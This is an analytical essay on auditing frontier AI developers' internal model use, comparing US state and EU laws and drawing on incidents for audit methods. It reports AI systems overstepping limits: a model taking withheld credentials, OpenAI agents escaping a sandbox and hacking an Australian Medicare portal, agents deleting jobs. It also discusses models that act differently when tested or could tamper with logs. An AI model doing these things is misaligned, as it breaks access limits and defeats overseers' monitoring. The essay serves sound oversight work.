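- An auditor can't take the job if a financial, business or employment relationship would reasonably be expected to impair her independence.
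- She can't evaluate controls that she materially designed, built or operated.
- She can't seek or negotiate a job with the developer while working on its audit.
- Her firm can't assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the developer with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.
- The team as a whole must have the necessary skills, so its members can divide the expertise between them.

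Licensed accountants are deemed to meet these rules and the rules on report contents if they cover the required subject matter and follow their own professional standards, including the AICPA's. The 2025 draft barred auditors from joining the developer for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets them take a job there as soon as they stop working on the audit. The draft was also narrower, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) described minimum standards only for audits under state statutes.

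Under AB 1405, the auditor's report must include her results, any deficiencies, and whether the developer followed the internal safety protocols within the scope of the audit. She must also disclose material gaps in her evidence or access. She owes the report only to the company she audited, and CalMatters' text of the bill doesn't require either of them to publish it. A bad report has no legal consequence under the bill. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose her registration, and the state can refer her to the attorney general. If she is an accountant, the California Board of Accountancy investigates instead.

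Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that "2027 is going to be the year of the AI audit". California will soon have a register, conduct rules and a list of approved organisations, which will make it easier for lawmakers to require audits later. Until they do so, developers can ignore all of these measures.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Some descriptions of the law are out of date. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists audits among developers' obligations and gives a later start date, but it predates an amendment the governor signed in March 2026.

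That amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), repealed the original article and replaced it with a text much like California's, dropping the original's audit requirement. Developers must publish and follow a framework that covers internal use, disclose how much third-party evaluators were involved in assessing any model they release, and send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use assessments.

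New York's law is somewhat stricter than California's in its details. A framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California's law requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one. An office within the Department of Financial Services receives the summaries and must agree to any schedule other than every three months. Penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. The law applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, so it would cover a model used only by staff in a Manhattan office.

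The office can also write rules, and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements. It could plausibly require developers to hand over audit reports they already have. Requiring them to commission an audit would stretch a power that concerns reporting and publication, and a developer would probably challenge it in court.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers can show that they comply by following the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one relevant here, and Meta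 refused to sign.

The Code goes further on internal assurance than any of the American laws. Signatories assign somebody, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board or a similar independent body assurance about whether the company's risk processes are adequate. An internal audit function or its equivalent supports that person, with external assurance "as appropriate". At least once a year, signatories also assess whether their frameworks are adequate and whether they are following them. The Code therefore covers adequacy, which Illinois mostly leaves out, but the company makes the assessment itself.

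Signatories make a firmer commitment to outside testing of models. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risk, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator after a proper search. These tests don't cover the company's controls on the model's use.

The Code covers internal use only partly. Before placing a model on the European market, signatories give a report on it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report describes how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or oversee other models. Regulators can therefore learn about months of internal use, but only when the company decides to sell the model in Europe.

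The AI Act is less clear about models that the company never sells. Its recitals, which explain how to interpret the Act, exclude models used solely for research and development before they reach the market. They also exempt some purely internal processes, but state that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant obligations. A developer using an unreleased model only for research would probably rely on the research exclusion, and a regulator on the statement about systemic risk.

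The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, request access to a model, including its source code, and either evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a developer with revenue of $20 billion, 3% would be $600 million, or 200 times Illinois's maximum fine for a repeat violation. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, an expert the Commission appoints doesn't depend on the developer for her next contract.

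### Should auditors test companies against their own policies?

Illinois has auditors test developers against their own frameworks because relying on these was much faster than writing technical rules. The major developers already had frameworks, while an agency writing rules from scratch would first have to settle questions that researchers still argue about. California has given its agency until 2028 just to decide who counts as a qualified auditor.

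Self-written policies can also change as quickly as the models do. Under the Illinois law, a developer can replace the test in its framework as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. These policies still constrain the company, because an executive who wants to skip a safety review must either break a public rule, which is illegal, or publicly explain why the company no longer needs the review.

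A developer can more easily pass an audit against its own policy if that policy is weak. Suppose one developer's framework requires two approvals before anyone uses an unreleased model, and another's requires only "access controls appropriate to the role". The first developer grants access 400 times, and three approvals come late. Its published report may list three deviations, and it could face a penalty. The second developer never records approvals, so its auditor has nothing specific to find. The second report would look cleaner, although the first developer is almost certainly more careful.

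Companies therefore have a reason to keep their frameworks vague. Every number in a framework is a commitment the company could violate, so its lawyers may advise moving the numbers into internal documents that the law doesn't oblige it to follow. For example, an Illinois auditor might have no reason to test OpenAI's 30-minute rule for serious alerts unless the company moved it into its framework.

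The objection is strongest for basic controls. Researchers disagree about how to test a model for hidden goals, so it makes sense to let each developer choose its method and change it. But they broadly agree that a company should know which models it is running, approve access before it begins, and keep logs that its research staff can't edit. These requirements would also stay useful as models change. A legislature could make them mandatory for every developer and leave the rest to the companies' frameworks.

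Illinois can make some progress without new rules. Auditors could use their assessment of internal controls to identify the parts of a framework that were too vague to test, and readers could then give a clean result less weight. Starting in 2029, the state's emergency management agency must publish an annual report that can recommend changes to the Act. By then the agency should have some audit reports to compare, and if the vaguest frameworks produce the cleanest reports, it will have a good reason to recommend minimum controls.

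| | Reaches internal use? | Must an outsider examine the developer? | Criteria | Who sees the report? | What follows from a bad one? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Illinois SB 315** | Yes, for catastrophic risks | Yes, every year from 2028 | The Act's duties and the developer's own framework | Public and state, with redactions | No automatic penalty; the state can sue over violations, up to $1 million, then $3 million |
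| **California SB 53** | Yes, through frameworks and confidential summaries | No; must disclose any outside evaluators' role at release | Developer's own framework | No audit report; the state gets summaries of the developer's own assessments | No audit; up to $1 million per violation of the law |
| **California SB 813** | Not specifically | No; voluntary | Standards still to come | No duty to publish a developer's results | Relevant in a lawsuit, but not conclusive |
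| **California AB 1405** | Yes, if state law makes the controls necessary | No; regulates auditors from 2029 | Suitable industry standards, where they exist | The audited company | Nothing under this law |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Yes, through frameworks and confidential summaries | No | Developer's own framework | No audit report; the state gets summaries of the developer's own assessments | No audit; up to $1 million, then $3 million, for violations of the law |
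| **EU AI Act and Code** | Partly; unclear for models never sold | Usually, to test models; outside process assurance only "as appropriate" | The Act, the Code and the developer's framework | AI Office; some summaries for the public | The Commission can order changes or withdrawal and fine up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

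## What a favourable report proves and what it leaves unknown

Suppose an auditor working under the Illinois law reports in 2028 that a developer substantially complied with its own framework. The auditor may have established only that staff followed an access rule in the cases she tested. The developer could still truthfully announce that it had passed an independent audit covering its internal models, and many people would take this to mean the models are safe.

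### Six claims a reader might take from the report

The table lists six claims that people could read into a favourable report, roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Are records enough? | Would the weights help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A rule exists** | The dated policy and proof that management adopted it | Yes | No |
| **The rule is well designed** | System settings, a walk through one request, attempts to get round the control | Only partly; someone must judge whether the control suits the danger | Slightly, since tests of the model may show whether it could defeat the control |
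| **Staff followed it in the tested cases** | Approval times and access logs for those cases | Yes, if they are genuine | No |
| **No improper access occurred** | Complete logs for every route to the model, compared with records that other people keep | Rarely | No |
| **Every internal model falls under the rule** | An inventory checked against chip use, stored files and suppliers' bills | Only if several independent sources agree | No |
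| **The model is safe to use internally** | Tests with the tools and permissions staff really give it, evidence from ordinary use, expert judgment | No | Yes, but they would not settle it |

An auditor needs some knowledge of the model to judge whether a rule is well designed. The settings can show that access stays closed until two people approve, but whether that is enough depends on what the model can do once it is running. Mythos Preview sometimes obtained credentials that Anthropic had deliberately withheld, so a control that relied on keeping credentials from it would have been badly designed. The auditor could learn about such behaviour from test results or by prompting the model, without holding the weights.

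Showing that no improper access occurred is much harder, because the auditor has to rule out every route to the model, including routes that nobody logged. Even with access to the weights, she couldn't tell whether somebody had copied them, because copying a file leaves the original unchanged. The most she can honestly report is that she looked for improper access in certain records and found none.

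Having the weights of all 14 models on a developer's inventory would not help an auditor find a fifteenth that the inventory omits. The rule that determines which models are covered may also exclude some. Anthropic's rule for Risk Reports, for example, excludes an internal model if the company decides that it doesn't add significantly to the risk.

Safety is the claim most people care about, and the only one for which the weights would clearly help. Researchers could use them to study the model's inner workings and test it without its safeguards, but they would also need to know how the company trained the model. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the report Anthropic published in August, gives figures for the kind of training pressure on written reasoning that METR had asked about in 2025. Anthropic estimated that its models' reasoning had leaked into how rewards were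 calculated in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 2.7% for Mythos 5. It had previously believed, more than once, that it had removed almost all such leaks. An auditor could not work out those percentages from the finished weights, and would need the training records and someone who knew what to look for in them.

The evidence can be particularly sparse when a company first decides to use a model internally. Anthropic's August report covers Model 2, which is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and which Anthropic plans to use only internally. Anthropic formally reviewed the model before staff used it and began with a limited deployment where controls were better. But according to Zvi, a review at this stage is much shorter than one before release, consists mostly of discussions among key people, and relies mostly or entirely on evidence from older checkpoints. Even if an auditor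 confirmed that every part of this review took place, readers still wouldn't know much about how the version in use behaves.

### When a correct finding misleads

An auditor can be right about everything she examined and still leave readers with the wrong idea of the company's risks. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error", which means judging a whole company by one part of it or by a simplified picture of it. They describe four kinds, all of which apply to internal use.

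The most obvious limit of a favourable report is that the audit may have missed a riskier model. Zvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% and Mythos 5 scored 50.3% on a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's own past research. An auditor who examined access only to Mythos 5 could correctly report that the controls worked, but readers would learn nothing about who was using Model 2, which did better on the research test.

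"Configuration drift" happens when the model stays the same but the system around it changes. A reviewer might approve an agent in March for work without internet access, and a team might turn on internet access in April. The approval would still be on file, but the reviewer never considered the system that is now running. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it was building controls to prevent employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. An auditor can look for drift by comparing the approved settings with the live ones on several dates that she chooses.

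Components that are each safe can also be unsafe in combination. In one incident from the August report, an Anthropic employee whose AI use nobody monitored gave an agent an open-ended task that involved starting more agents in a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of old instructions, the new agents ran without permission checks or monitoring. Anthropic noticed when the agent deleted several other jobs, apparently by accident.

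Each part of this arrangement was probably defensible on its own. There are reasons to exempt some staff from monitoring, to let agents start other agents, and to skip permission checks in a sealed environment. An auditor who tested one control at a time might have accepted all three. She would have been more likely to see the danger if she had followed a single job from start to finish and checked at each step which controls still applied.

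The remaining error is for an auditor to examine the strong security around a product and miss weak security around research. A developer may protect its public service with logins, usage limits and abuse monitoring, but leave its training computers, code or stored weights more exposed. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have stolen AI research secrets from at least two frontier companies. Research security matters more in an audit of internal use, because the company keeps its newest models on its research systems. Documented isolation can also fail in operation, as it did in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of a sealed test environment and breached Hugging Face (ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*).

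### The gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters

Anthropic uses classifiers, automated filters that check conversations with a model, to block help with making biological weapons. It also runs human feedback platforms, where contractors converse with models and rate their answers. In August 2026 it disclosed that the classifiers had not run on these platforms from May 2025, when it first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026. According to the company's report, as covered in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic conceded that someone with dangerous intentions could probably have got a job at one of the vendors.

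The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so flagged conversations never reached reviewers. The only way to find them later was to go back to the raw transcripts.

Anthropic eventually did this by having one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, check everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises in which people deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, but it concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

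No outside review had found the gap. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, published while the filters were still off, did not address the feedback platforms as a source of risk. METR's review of that report used non-public material but covered only the section on automated research, so METR had no particular reason to look at the filters. Since April, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, has had the power to request an external review of a Risk Report (Anthropic). It did not request one for the August report.

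Several ordinary audit steps would have missed the gap too. If the auditor had asked staff whether the classifiers were running, they would probably have said yes and believed it. If she had tested the public service, she would have found the classifiers working there. If she had sampled flagged conversations to check that somebody had reviewed each one, the sample could not have included any from the feedback platforms, because the system had not recorded them. She could then have reported that she found no deviations. Examining the model's weights would not have revealed the gap either, because the classifiers are separate from the model.

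The auditor could have found the problem in other ways with fairly little effort. She could have listed every route by which people reach Anthropic's models and sent a harmless test message, designed to trigger the filter, through each one. She could have asked for every setting that disables a safeguard, with the name of the person who approved it and the date it was due to end. Or she could have compared each platform's traffic with the number of conversations the filters had flagged there. Zero flags in 133 million exchanges would have looked very strange, especially as people were trying to get harmful answers on those platforms.

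The size of her sample would hardly have mattered. The filters checked none of the traffic on these platforms, so she could have discovered the problem by picking a single conversation there and asking for proof that a filter had checked it. She could not have discovered it from conversations on the public service, even with a sample of 10,000.

All of these steps depend on the auditor knowing that the platforms are in her scope, and Anthropic itself had overlooked them. This is a strong reason for her to build her own list of systems instead of accepting management's. She can build it from computing records and suppliers' invoices, since fifty thousand contractors would be hard to miss in the invoices.

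Anthropic learned of a second failure on the same platforms through an outside tip. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key, which lets its holder send requests to models, and used it for work nobody had assigned them. The key gave access to Mythos Preview without the biological filters for roughly two weeks. According to The Next Web, Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it. An auditor who checked approvals would have missed it, because the contractors had never asked for one. She might have found it by listing the accounts that had used Mythos Preview and checking whether each had been approved.

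### A delay that an auditor can measure

An auditor can measure the timing of some failures to the day. In June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending hacked into an Australian government portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the sequence of events from documents the government later tabled in parliament.

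| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| **19 June** | The agent gets into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
| **By 12 August** | OpenAI's security team documents the incident internally | 54 |
| **10 September** | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| **11 September** | The agency's staff notice the email | 84 |
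| **19 September** | The prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

(Prime Minister Anthony Albanese initially dated the breach to 18 July, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).)

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency. It then sent the news to a mailbox for security tips from the public. ITPro reports that the company explained the delay by saying it had been "validating and investigating the facts". Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the response "was not good enough" and that it is better to tell people early, even with partial information (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

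To test a notification rule, an auditor needs the first internal record of each incident, a copy of the notice and a deadline. In September OpenAI announced that it would publicly report incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed minor investigation. The notice to Services Australia took about 20 business days. This gives some idea of how demanding the new deadlines are, although they didn't apply to that notice because they came later and concern public reports.

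A deadline for telling the victim would be a useful addition. It should run from the moment staff first record the incident, because a company could delay a deadline that began only when it judged the incident "ready for disclosure". The rule should also specify who must receive the notice, since an email to a public mailbox would satisfy a rule that required only "notification".

OpenAI has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its agents. An auditor could calculate how long OpenAI took to notify each one and report the median and the longest delay, so that readers needn't judge the company by its most notorious case. Australia's federal auditor has already examined Services Australia in this way. Of the 165 data breaches the agency reported to the privacy regulator between 2018–19 and 2024–25, it reported 117 at least 50 days after learning about them, according to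 iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*.

However, these tests start from what the company already knows. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during a review of billions of agent runs, and Kwon agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. If a developer didn't search its old runs, it would have no incident on file, and an auditor would find no late notice. The auditor should also measure how long each incident took to discover and ask how much of the company's past activity anyone has searched.

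### When a model can influence the evidence

Logs are weaker evidence of what an agent did if the agent can change them. A model that can alter the systems that record its work could in principle tamper with those records if it pursued aims its developer didn't intend. An auditor who read only the records might see nothing wrong.

The usual defence in accounting is to stop the people who handle the money from keeping the books. An AI developer can do something similar by storing logs where neither its agents nor its research staff can edit them. The auditor can check which credentials can change the logs, and compare the logs with records held outside the company. If she finds that an agent could have changed its own log, she should give the log about as much weight as a manager's own account of his conduct. Her report should mention this weakness even if there is no sign of tampering.

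A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic argues that this only partly undermines its assessments of whether its models behave as intended, while Zvi suspects it could undermine them quite a lot. The problem affects audits of processes too, because reviewers use test results, among other records, when they approve a model. The auditor may confirm that the tests took place, that the results are genuine and that the reviewer read them, but the model could still act differently in ordinary work.

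An auditor can deal fairly well with people who behave differently under inspection by arriving unannounced. For a model, she would want evidence from ordinary use, gathered at times and in ways the model can't predict. Researchers with access to the weights could also look for internal signs that the model recognises tests, but these would give her more evidence to weigh rather than a reliable answer.

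### Do audits reward paperwork?

Michael Power, a professor of accounting, made the broader objection in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits can become rituals. Auditors can't observe everything an organisation does, so they examine its systems of control, and the organisation learns to produce whatever records the auditors want to see. The result reassures the public even though the auditors may have looked very little at the work itself.

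Brundage and colleagues similarly worry that auditors of AI will drift towards "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant". Services Australia provides an example from government. In September 2023 its internal auditors found that staff weren't assessing data breaches within the 30-day legal limit, and recommended a central register. The agency marked the recommendations as closed the next month. Anyone relying on its list would have thought they had been carried out, but iTnews reports that the federal auditor had not verified this.

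The natural reply to Power is that good auditors go beyond records by trying to get in without approval, turning up unannounced, and taking confidential reports from staff. The gap in Anthropic's filters supports this reply, because an auditor could have learned more from one test message on the right platform than from a week of reading accurate policies about the filters.

Staff can also report things that no auditor would think to test. In February 2026, Anthropic revised its policy on reporting violations, adding more channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation (Anthropic). Such channels work only if employees feel safe using them and notice the problem in the first place. According to Zvi, Anthropic misconfigured the filters that should have kept certain harmful transcripts out of its training data, and nobody noticed for several generations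 of models.

Surprise visits work well for checking whether a control operates. They work much less well for checking a reviewer's judgment, because an auditor can't see whether the reviewer is thinking hard about the test results or has already decided to approve.

Live tests also don't remove the incentive Power described. A developer that keeps poor records may look better than one that searches for its own failures and writes them down, because the auditor has less to report. The Next Web notes that none of Anthropic's rivals has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so Anthropic's disclosures don't show that its controls are the worst. An auditor can counteract the incentive a little by treating missing records as a finding.

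Readers can judge how far Power's objection applies to a report by looking at how the auditor tested each control. The objection is largely right if she mostly read policies and interviewed managers. It is much weaker if she tried to defeat the controls, compared records kept by different people, and chose the dates herself.

### A conclusion an auditor could sign

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind every finding, and want the finding to expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, because a change to a system can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. A finding about a past period still stands unless new evidence contradicts it, but once it has expired, it no longer gives readers a reason to think that the controls still work.

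An auditor who had tested the 90-day access rule at a hypothetical developer, with research computers and contractor platforms in scope, might truthfully sign the following:

> We examined two controls on access to unreleased models from 1 January to 30 June 2027, covering the 14 models, six computing clusters and two contractor platforms listed in the appendix. The first control requires a model's owner and a safety reviewer to approve any person's or agent's access before it begins. The second removes access after 90 days unless both approve a new request. We obtained reasonable assurance that, in all material respects, both controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period. We checked all 400 recorded grants and found three in which access opened before the second approval, by 12, 40 and 80 minutes. We found no use of that access before the approval in logs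 that research staff and agents cannot edit. We also compared the accounts that used the models with the approved accounts, and total chip use with the cloud supplier's bills, and found no unexplained use. These comparisons could miss brief use or the copying of weights, so we do not conclude that no improper access occurred. We did not test the models or inspect their weights. We express no opinion on whether the reviewers' safety judgments were correct, whether the developer has other models, or whether any model is safe to use, and we claim no AI Assurance Level. This report expires as evidence of current controls at the end of 31 December 2027, or sooner if the developer changes the approval rule or the access system, uses an unreleased model or platform that is not in the appendix, gives agents permission to edit the logs, or discovers access that the logs did not record. The developer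 has agreed to publish a notice within five business days of any of these events.
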